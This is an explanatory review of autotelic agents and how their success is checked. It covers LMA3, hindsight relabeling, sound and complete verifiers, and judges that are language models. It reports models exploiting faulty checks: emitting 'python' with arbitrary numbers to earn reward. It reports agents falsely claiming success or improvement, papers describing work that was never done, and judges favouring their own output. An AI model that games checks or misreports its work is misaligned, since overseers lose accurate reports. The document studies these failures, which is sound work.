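# Checkable success and open-ended goals in agents that set their own tasks

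## Agents that set their own tasks, and how success is checked

An autotelic agent is an AI agent that generates its own goals and learns by pursuing them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) took the word from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal) in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and an engineer chooses the task and writes the reward. An autotelic agent sets its own task and, in many designs, also supplies the reward.

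The idea of agents that set their own tasks comes from developmental robotics, which models machine learning on how children learn. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes how children in free play discover things they can make happen, adopt them as goals, and avoid spending long on goals that are too easy or too hard. Many early artificial versions had goals such as a position in a maze or a target image. Language models widened the choice because they can write a goal as a sentence. For example, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) extends a standard language-model agent, which alternates reasoning with action, so that it also writes tasks for itself.

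### The loop

An agent that sets its own tasks also attempts them, judges the attempts and learns from the results. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes proposal, solving and evaluation as the traditional loop of self-play, in which a model trains on problems it has made up. The proposer invents tasks and the solver attempts them, though one model may play both roles. The check is the procedure that determines whether the solver succeeded, and papers often call it a verifier.

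Learning can mean storing the attempt in a memory and retrieving it as an example when a similar task comes up, or adjusting the model's weights. In a common method for adjusting the weights, the solver makes several attempts at one task, the check gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and the training algorithm uses these rewards to compute an "advantage".

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

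where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the task. Designers therefore often watch the solve rate, the share of attempts that the check accepts, and steer the proposer towards tasks of middling difficulty. So the check has two effects: it marks the attempts, and through the solve rate it helps to decide which tasks come next.

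### A goal is a description plus a check

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact representation of the goal, such as a target position or a sentence, and $R_g$ is a "goal-achievement function" that measures progress towards it. The agent needs $R_g$ to learn how to achieve the goal.

CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen, shows how much depends on the way success is checked. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to run LMA3, an agent with goals in ordinary language and a language model that judges whether it has achieved them. The game tracks whether the yellow potato is sliced, so a few lines of code can check the goal "slice the yellow potato" against the game's state.

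"Tidy up the kitchen" is harder to check, since no variable in the game records tidiness. Somebody has to decide what counts as tidy, and people will disagree about cases such as a potato on a dining chair. LMA3's own version of the goal was "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". The added words supply a condition that code could test, but they also narrow the goal, because a kitchen with the knife in its drawer and food on every chair would pass.

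LMA3's goals did not include "cook something a guest will enjoy". Success at that goal could not be checked in CookingWorld, because the evidence would be a person's reaction to the meal and the environment has no guest. A language model could only predict that reaction, based on what people have written about food.

### Kinds of check

The loosest check is self-critique, in which the agent, or the same model in the same context, judges its own work. A misreading that spoiled the attempt can also spoil the verdict. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated houses by giving models only a camera view and comparing each model's final report with the hidden state of the house. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each brought about the required state in roughly 40% of episodes, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 both did so and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes,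 and InternVL3.5-38B in only 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without reporting anything, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to make reports that the state of the house did not support. Newer models still have trouble judging when a task is complete. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this among other difficulties when it tested nine agent configurations on robot-arm tasks with a hidden check. The best configuration, built on GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 73.3% of attempts.

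A separate judge is a different model or a separate instance of the same one. It doesn't have to share the agent's context, but its verdict is still a judgment that can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checks. In one study, a language-model judge produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on a set of mathematics problems. In another, judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

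A grounded check relies on something other than a model's opinion. One example is reading the potato's state. Another is execution, which means running a program and checking its output. Tests are a form of execution in which someone has fixed the inputs and expected outputs beforehand. The strictest case is formal proof, where a proof checker such as Lean goes through every step of the argument that a statement holds.

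Grounded checks can also fail. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks with tests, in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

### Sound and complete checks

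In program verification terms, a check is sound if it never accepts a result that fails the task as its author specified it, and complete if it never rejects a true success. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) defines both properties separately for each problem, so one check can be sound for some tasks and unsound for others.

Suppose the answer to a sum is one half, and the check accepts only the characters "1/2". The check is sound for this problem because it accepts no wrong answers, but it is incomplete because it rejects "0.5". Now suppose a program is supposed to return the larger of two numbers, and it is tested only on the inputs 2 and 5. Every correct program passes, so the test is complete, but it is unsound because a program that always returns its second input also passes.

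A check for whether the potato was sliced can be both sound and complete, because it concerns one recorded fact in a small game. No general-purpose analysis of programs can be both, a result that goes back to Rice in 1953. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves something similar for an agent that vets its own replacements. Suppose a procedure $V$ always returns a verdict on whether a new agent $q$ scores higher than the current agent $p$. We can build $q$ to compute $V$'s verdict on $q$, then perform badly if the verdict is "approve" and well if it is "reject". If $V$ approves $q$, it has approved an agent that is no improvement, so $V$ is unsound. If $V$ rejects $q$, it has rejected an improvement, so $V$ is incomplete.

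The proof uses only one contrived program, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary check goes wrong. But a designer who wants a single automatic check to cover all programs has to choose which error to accept.

### What a false success does to a learner

A false rejection mostly wastes an attempt. A false acceptance turns into teaching material.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, showed this with three agents that store past runs and retrieve them as examples. One answers questions about hospital records, one plans short driving paths and one identifies network attacks. The researchers varied only the rule for what went into memory. The figures are percentages of tasks the agents did correctly.

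| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and on the driving task, storing even the runs that a language model had approved did harm. When a stored task closely resembles the current one, the agent's output tends to follow the stored output, even if that output was wrong, and the agent may then store the copy too. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error's influence on later behaviour from its "reproduction", which happens when a new memory distilled from that behaviour encodes the influence again. Deleting the original entry would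 then no longer remove the error. LMA3 has a related weakness because it keeps the shortest sequence of actions credited with reaching each goal, so a wrongly credited shortcut can replace a longer sequence that worked.

Training on false successes can do worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums with decimals, where the true answer is always available, and planted errors in the check. In one run the check accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean check. When the check accepted "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. The advantage formula explains both outcomes. A wrong answer that contains the accepted word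 earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces whatever way of answering accompanies the word, whether that is inventing a number after some code or working out the sum. Once every response passes, the model stops learning from the training.

False rejections did far less harm in the same experiments. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

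Some evidence points the other way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training on programming tasks whose tests had natural gaps and finds that the average effect on held-out tasks was bounded, though the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its runs do not establish that false acceptances are intrinsically more harmful than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by asking whether the model can find and reproduce whatever fools the check. Even a rare error may ruin the training if the model can do this; otherwise the error behaves much like noise. This explanation seems right, but people chose the tasks in all these experiments. An agent that picks its own tasks can also drift towards ones where its check is easy to fool.

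### Open-endedness, and the price of a strict check

The obvious remedy is to use a task filter, a rule that decides which proposed tasks may enter training, to admit only goals with a trustworthy check. Much of the field already does this. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in domains such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that training with a proposer and a solver works remarkably well where such a program exists and runs into more difficulty elsewhere. But the filter may take away the agent's open-endedness, its capacity to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from.

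That definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine a system that turns out a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, programs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if there is always something less predictable still to come: for every $t$ and every later $T$ there is a $T' > T$ with

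$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system produces things that an observer finds both new and instructive. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and is no longer surprised. If somebody keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of noise, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and instructive, but a mouse could learn nothing from them, and a superintelligent alien might find none of them new.

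Researchers want this property because a list of goals eventually runs out. People can list only goals they have already thought of, which leaves out the discoveries they would value most. Making the list longer is not enough to solve this. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, produced little that was new after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. An agent that can invent goals nobody listed might keep producing new behavior.

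Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. The objection is a good one, but their definition requires a reward. Hughes and colleagues can count an unfamiliar dinner as a contribution if an observer learns from it. Under Zhu and Van Roy's definition, the dinner doesn't count until something scores it, so open-endedness itself depends on a check.

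A kitchen agent restricted to goals like a sliced potato would seldom learn from a false success. It could slice, fry and put away everything in the room, in more combinations than a person could easily list. But it would never try to please a guest, and it would tidy only if someone had already defined tidiness in terms of the positions of objects. How much an agent loses by pursuing only goals whose success can be checked from the state of its world depends on which goals this rules out. If they are mostly vague wordings of things the agent can do anyway, a strict filter does little harm. If they are where new and useful skills come from, designers will have to accept weaker checks or find better ones.

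## LMA3: goals in ordinary language, judged by a language model

LMA3 uses the weaker check, in which a language model judges success. Colas and colleagues built a kitchen agent that collected thousands of goals this way. It is harder to say how many of those goals the agent could achieve, because that depends on both how often the judge was wrong and how often the agent's attempts succeeded.

### Relabeling a failure

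An agent with hard goals mostly fails, so it wastes most of its experience if it learns only from success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposes changing the goal after the attempt. In the paper's example, a hockey player's shot passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from them how to hit that spot. With this method, called hindsight relabeling, the agent stores a failed attempt with a goal that the attempt did achieve and learns from it as a success.

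Write $f_g(s)=1$ if state $s$ satisfies goal $g$. The method needs a rule $m$ that turns any state into a goal which that state satisfies:

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

For a robot pushing a box, $m(s)$ is the place where the box ended up. Such a label can't be false, because the program copies it from the state. Relabeling can also greatly improve learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on turning one string of bits into another, one flip at a time, with no credit for partial matches. The algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

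Goals in ordinary language come with no such rule, so somebody has to look at what happened and describe it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) used a simulated partner for this in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. The partner was a program that could read the state of the world. Their agent, IMAGINE, moved around a flat world of animals, plants and furniture, where it could grasp objects and make living things grow by bringing them food or water. After each episode, the partner listed what the agent had done, such as grasping a red cat. The agent adopted these descriptions as goals and used them to train a network that judged whether a scene matched a sentence.

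IMAGINE then made up new goals by swapping words. After seeing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it turned "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the partner had never mentioned. Applied to all the partner's sentences, this method produced 136 new ones, 56 of which described something the agent could do. Most of the others were like "grow red lamp", which is impossible because lamps can't grow.

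The learned judge's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with both false acceptances and missed successes, was 0.98 on goals the partner had described but only 0.64 on goals it had not. Even so, the agent learned real skills from it. Nobody told IMAGINE that plants grow, or that they need water and not food. At first it brought them either one, as it would for an animal, but its judge rewarded only water, and the agent gradually learned to bring that. Its average success rate on undescribed goals was 76% with imagined goals and 51% without them.

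IMAGINE could only rearrange words it had heard. The partner never used the word "flower", so the agent never imagined a goal about one. LMA3 replaces the partner with a language model trained on human writing, so the agent's goals are no longer limited to a partner's vocabulary.

### One language model in three roles

CookingWorld has seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The game has 143 possible actions, about 30 to 50 of which are available at any moment. Every episode lasts 25 steps and begins in the same state, and the same actions always have the same effects. Colas and colleagues used one model, the version of ChatGPT current in early 2023, for three jobs.

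After each episode, the model acts as a relabeler. It reads a written record of the agent's actions and observations and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which the agent achieved each one. The listed goals don't have to be ones the agent was pursuing.

In a separate request, the model acts as the reward function. It receives the same record and a list of goals, and determines which ones the agent achieved and when. The list contains the goal the agent was pursuing and the relabeler's descriptions, which need checking because they may include things the agent didn't do.

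From episode 4,000, the model also acts as a goal generator. It receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then proposes a new goal and a plan made of two to four of the old ones. One goal was to serve a roasted sliced yellow potato with a fried diced green apple. The plan was to dice and fry the apple, slice the potato, and cook the potato in the oven.

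For each description that passes the reward function, LMA3 stores the shortest sequence of actions it has found, from the start of the episode to the step of completion. To follow a plan, it replays the stored sequences one after another, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then tries random actions, favouring those it has rarely used. No neural network chooses the actions. Colas and colleagues kept the learning this simple to save money. Their experiments took 550,000 requests to ChatGPT and cost about $4,400.

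The reward function counts as a separate judge because each request starts with a fresh context, but it checks descriptions that the same model wrote.

In return, the agent can choose from a very wide range of goals. It discovered "waste food" and "cook two red ingredients", and it can pursue goals that depend on the order of events, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. An agent that never touched the dishwasher could leave the kitchen in the same state, so a check of only the final state would count this as success. A model that reads the whole record can distinguish the two cases.

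### Counting goals

LMA3 found about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. For comparison, Colas and colleagues built an agent with a fixed list of 69 goals and exact code to detect when each was achieved. Nearly all of these goals involved picking up, cooking, cutting or eating food, or opening containers.

To measure variety, the researchers sorted descriptions by the stem of their first word, so that "cut the apple" belongs to the kind "cut". If $p_s$ is the share of goals with stem $s$, their measure of diversity, which ecologists use for species, is

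$$D^q = \left(\sum_s p_s^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

$D^0$ is the number of stems. As $q$ approaches 1, the measure also reflects how evenly the goals are spread across stems. A hundred goals split evenly between "cut" and "cook" have $D^0=2$ and $D^1=2$. If 99 of them begin with "cut", $D^0$ is still 2 but $D^1$ drops to about 1.06. LMA3 did far better than the fixed list on these measures, and better still when the relabeler's prompt contained more elaborate examples, such as "open three containers" in place of "open the trash can".

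These measures are sensitive to wording, though. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that "grab" and "pick up" count as different kinds of action. By the first-word rule, "aim" and "choose" also count as new kinds of action in two of their examples of discovered goals: "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish" and "choose to place an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter".

The researchers did not count how many of the 9,000 descriptions are near-synonyms. One of LMA3's plans has the agent "pick up" an apple and "take" a potato, then put one in the "cupboard" and the other in the "kitchen cabinet", which are the same piece of furniture. Three verbs for putting, two nouns for the cupboard and an optional "kitchen" give twelve descriptions of one act. If every achievement had twelve wordings, the 9,000 descriptions would describe only 750 achievements. But 143 actions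 make more than 10,000 pairs, so even this small game may allow thousands of distinct goals. Counting the distinct goals would require grouping the descriptions by what has to happen in the game for each to be true.

The 69 hand-written goals offer a firmer test. Colas and colleagues ran the exact detector over all the action sequences in the trained agents' memories and relabeled any sequence that achieved one of the 69. With these labels and no further practice, LMA3 succeeded on 98% of the goals. It had evidently achieved nearly all of them at some point, even where the relabeler had described something else.

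That is a good result for exploration, but it isn't evidence that the language model's labels were right, because the exact detector replaced them. It is also unclear how much the invented goals contributed, because the agent scored the same 0.98 without the goal generator and the elaborate examples, and none of the comparison agents acted purely at random.

A large collection of goals can hinder learning. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, studied an agent in a text game about household science, where the hardest goals involved freezing and boiling water. The check was exact, because a goal counted as achieved only if its text appeared word for word in the game's description of the room. When a program relabeled attempts with only 14 relevant goals, the agent averaged about 72 on the evaluation. When the program relabeled them with everything that had happened,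 the agent accumulated around 50,000 goals, all of them genuinely achieved, and scored zero, although the researchers stopped that run halfway. It spent nearly all of its practice on trivia, such as which container was inside which other container.

### How a judge's errors grow when success is rare

Colas and colleagues compared the reward function with human labels on 100 trajectories, 56 successes and 44 failures. The function wrongly rejected 9% of the successes and wrongly accepted 9% of the failures.

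A 9% error rate sounds tolerable, but what matters to a learner is the share of accepted attempts that are real successes. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $a$ the rate of false acceptance and $b$ the rate of false rejection. Then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b) + (1-s)a}.$$

With $a=b=0.09$, this is what happens to 10,000 attempts:

| Attempts that truly succeed | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of acceptances that are real |
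|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,550 | 450 | 91% |
| 20% | 1,820 | 720 | 72% |
| 5% | 455 | 855 | 35% |
| 1% | 91 | 891 | 9% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but an agent that seldom succeeds gives it many more failures to accept by mistake. When the true success rate is below 9%, most of the attempts the agent learns from as successes are actually failures.

These figures are uncertain because the 9% false acceptance rate comes from only four mistakes in 44 failures. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. At a true success rate of 5%, real successes could therefore make up anywhere from under a fifth to over half of what the judge accepts. The calculation also assumes that the judge is as reliable on hard goals as on easy ones, which nobody tested.

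If a goal is impossible, any judgment that the agent achieved it is wrong. An exact check prevents this error. Teodorescu and colleagues gave one agent their 14 goals plus 100 impossible ones, each asking for a substance with a made-up name, and its score did not differ significantly from the ordinary agent's. The impossible goals only led it to explore. IMAGINE, which uses a learned judge, was less robust. When the researchers made more of its imagined sentences meaningless, imagining goals no longer significantly improved its success on new ones.

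Relabeling gives LMA3 some protection, because a description of what has just happened is more likely to be true than a claim to have achieved something ambitious. This puts the relabeler's goals nearer the top of the table and helps to explain why the method remains useful with language models. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs by agents that browse the web and use software tools. An agent looking for a supplier below a price limit might compare seven and come back with only one, priced slightly above the limit. The run fails but still shows how to compare suppliers. When a single model judged the new labels, human raters found 94.1% of them correct on a set of web tasks. The figure rose to 97.1% when Ding discarded runs with serious errors and added a different model as a second judge. Adding the relabeled failures to the training data raised success on web tasks by 7.6 to 8.7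 percentage points over training on successes alone.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) also found that relabeling improved success on every benchmark it used. BREW runs the agent again on the new task instead of relying only on the record of the earlier run. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots. It trains a policy on the tasks the policy happened to complete in failed attempts, so that it gets better at the task it failed.

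LMA3's goal generator has less protection against errors because it proposes things the agent has not yet done. It also builds on earlier verdicts. If each goal in its memory has a 91% chance of being real and the errors are independent, a plan that uses four of them has a 69% chance that all four are real.

### Why the shortest sequence may be a false one

LMA3's rule for storing sequences can make a false success permanent. This is a deduction from the method, and Colas and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

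Suppose the shortest way to slice a potato takes four actions: open the drawer, take the knife, take the potato, slice it. The agent has done this and stored the sequence. Later it does the first three actions but never slices the potato, and the reward function mistakenly counts them as a success. The false sequence replaces the true one because it is shorter. After that, only an even shorter sequence could replace it, and that would also be false, because slicing the potato takes at least four actions.

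The same argument holds for any goal. If $L$ is the length of the shortest sequence that truly achieves the goal, a single wrongly accepted sequence of fewer than $L$ actions permanently excludes every correct one. Failed attempts are often this short because they leave out a step. The risk also grows with the number of failed attempts. If ten different failed attempts each have an independent 9% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 61%.

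A mistake about timing has the same effect as a mistake about success. One of the worked examples in the relabeler's prompt gets the timing wrong. The player picks up a yellow potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the sample answer gives step 84 for "cut a yellow potato". If ChatGPT followed this example and LMA3 ended the record at the step it gave, the stored sequence would end with the potato still whole.

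Replaying the sequence would probably not reveal the error. The game is deterministic, so the agent would produce the same record, and Colas and colleagues set the reward function to return its most likely output, so it would tend to give the same result. The 0.98 result doesn't rule out the problem either, because the exact detector searched every stored sequence, whatever its label. The researchers also tested how well the agents had mastered the goals they discovered, but scored that test with the same reward function.

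A designer could replay each sequence before storing it and check the result with something other than the same model. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, so a program checks whether the agent reached the goal. But the code has to capture what the goal means, which is difficult for goals like "waste food".

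### Mostly recipes

The goal generator was supposed to supply the more ambitious goals, but Colas and colleagues report that its complex goals were all recipes of some kind, such as meals that were vegetarian, colourful or made with particular ingredients. The generator increased the diversity of discovered goals only slightly, so most of LMA3's variety came from the relabeler's descriptions of what the agent had already done.

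The researchers blame the environment, a single kitchen with a few ingredients and appliances. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, had expected something similar, since an agent that learns language by acting can learn only as much of it as it can use in its environment. The explanation is plausible, but the model's own tendencies in choosing goals may also have contributed, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models and people choose goals differently.

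Colas and colleagues suggest moving to a larger world, such as the building game Minecraft, where the generator could propose more goals. The agent would also have more goals that it seldom achieves, and for those a judge with LMA3's error rates would accept more failures than successes.

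## Self-judgement, a separate judge and measured outcomes compared

In LMA3, the model that judged the agent's work had also written many of the descriptions it was checking. A designer could replace this judge with a stronger, independent model if it is biased or careless, or give it better evidence of what happened if it can't see whether the agent succeeded.

### Models judging their own work

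In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes performed worse after trying. Revision lowers accuracy whenever a model changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, which can easily happen if it can't tell which are which.

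Models also favour text they wrote themselves. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models can recognise their own text and that this ability correlates linearly with how strongly they prefer it. If so, a fresh instance of the same model is likely to share the preference.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that advanced capability does not reduce a model's preference for its own output and can worsen it. This preference matters because even the newest models still produce flawed work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for employees. An agent that favours its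 own output could keep a flawed attempt as an example to learn from even when a better one was available.

Agents also misjudge whether they have finished. The software company Zapier tests agents on office workflows that span several applications. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports an analysis in which Claude Opus declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

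Some newer models instead understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated customers and end each message with a tag for the stage the task had reached. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the environment. On telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 was usually right before it acted and after it finished, but in the middle of a task it was right at most 11.5% of the time. After the researchers removed some formatting around its tags, GPT-6 Astra was right at every point in the middle of a task. When the task was complete, it was right only 48.1% of the time, and its wrong tags all named an earlier stage, which is a safer mistake for a learner than naming a later one.

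A separate judge should reduce self-preference if it is independent of the systems it judges. Inc. Russia describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers and failed 114 of them on scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the systems had not done. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in about two thirds of cases. But GPT-6 Astra was one of the nine competitors, and it had written 11 of the 21 papers that passed. It may have been the best system, but that would be easier to believe if the judge had come from another developer.

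Some of those papers contained figures that contradicted the systems' own logs. Even an impartial, intelligent judge could not have found these contradictions by reading the papers alone.

### One agent, three evaluators

Park and Choi tried to separate the quality of a judge from the quality of its evidence. They used the same agent throughout and changed only the evaluator that decided whether to keep its work.

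The agent's task was to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the steps of the sign-up process and the marketing text. The visitors were simulated. A program measured four features of the site: whether the page had a clear call to action, how much data it contained, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. It then combined them into a probability of signing up, using a weighted logistic function. In its standard form this is

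$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4)}},$$

where the $x$ values are the features and the weights $w$ determine how much each one helps or hurts. The program applied this probability to a fixed group of simulated users and counted the sign-ups. It reused the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so luck could not make a better page look worse.

The researchers also made sure that the agent could affect the count only by changing the website. The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the website's files, but the agent could not reach the simulator's records. Before each run, the researchers checked that they could fetch a secret string from the simulator's network and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. They searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never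 found it.

Each run lasted six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and the evaluator either accepted it, which made it live, or rejected it, which restored the previous version. The agent then received feedback. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each:

- **Self-report** accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and given a reason for the edit.
- **The strong judge** was a separate model, more capable than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the differences from the live version and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could bloat the page and reduce sign-ups. It did not see the sign-up count.
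- **Measured outcome** accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. This was the only grounded check of the three.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them (56%). Its claim was the same whether or not the change worked, so it carried no information, and the self-report evaluator accepted everything.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
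|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured outcome | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is not a discovery, because this evaluator by definition rejects any change that does not raise sign-ups. For the same reason, its final figure always equals its peak. If $D_t$ is the number of sign-ups on the live site after cycle $t$ and $C_t$ is the number the proposed version would get, then measured outcome gives

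$$D_t = \max(D_{t-1}, C_t),$$

while self-report gives $D_t = C_t$, however bad the proposal.

Runs with all three evaluators finished well above the starting average of 33.3, because the original site had obvious faults. In one self-report run, the agent removed two steps from the process, rewrote the landing page with a clear call to action, and removed a verification step. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from other users, an email box and a named customer's testimonial. It presented each of these as an improvement too, but sign-ups fell to 91. Self-report did no harm while the agent's ideas were good, but it gave the agent no signal to stop when they ran out.

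### What the strong judge got wrong

The strong judge made mistakes in both directions. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups. Of the changes that would have raised sign-ups, it rejected 38%. These percentages have different denominators, and both are small. Park and Choi's rates correspond to the following counts:

| | Raised sign-ups | Did not raise sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | 4 |
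| Rejected | 3 | 6 |

The 44% is four out of nine, and the 38% is three out of eight. The judge accepted 63% of the good changes and 40% of the others. If it had picked nine of the 18 changes at random, it would have done at least this well about 32% of the time, treating the cycles as independent. Park and Choi describe the judge's verdicts in one place as leaning the right way and in another as effectively independent of the result. Eighteen cycles are too few to tell which description is right.

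The judge accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because it seemed clean and easy to use, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also accepted a change that put short praise from other users above the call to action, and sign-ups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites because it flagged some of their links as broken, but one would have added 15 sign-ups and the other 16.

A competent marketer might have given most of the judge's reasons. The judge had the files, so it could work out the features $x$, such as the length of the text, but not the weights $w$, because nothing in the files showed how visitors would respond to a longer text. A more intelligent judge might have guessed better if its general knowledge of websites happened to fit these visitors, but it would still have been guessing.

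The judge also couldn't learn from its mistakes, because it saw its own earlier verdicts but not what had happened to sign-ups afterwards. If it had seen the results of past changes, it might have estimated some of the weights and improved. Park and Choi did not try this, but it would be worth testing, because such a judge could evaluate some changes that would otherwise have to be measured.

### When success is visible in the text

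Park and Choi then gave the same evaluators a task where they expected the gap to close. The website now had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator received the list of requirements, and anyone could check whether the website met them by reading the files.

On this task, the strong judge accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected every change that did not, including the polishing that the agent kept proposing after it had met all five requirements. Under self-report, the agent still accepted every change, and half of them achieved nothing. So an independent judge can be much better than self-report, as long as it can see the evidence.

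An earlier version of the experiment supports this by accident. The judge received truncated input without the differences from the live version, and 17% of the changes it accepted on this task were unproductive. The figure fell to zero when the researchers gave it the full text, the differences and its past verdicts.

However, the two tasks differ in more than where the evidence is. Counting five listed items is much easier than predicting behaviour. The unproductive changes on the list task also did no harm, while those the judge accepted on the sign-up task all reduced sign-ups. A closer control would have kept the sign-up task and shown the judge the simulator's formula. If the judge had then stopped making mistakes, the missing weights would clearly explain the earlier ones.

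Other research has found mixed results for judges that do have the evidence. Park and Choi cite *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks. They also cite Advani (2026), who studied agents that declared success when the state of the environment showed failure. No combination of five judges and five prompts detected these cases reliably, although a program could check the tasks. A reliable verdict seems to require both good evidence and a judge that uses it.

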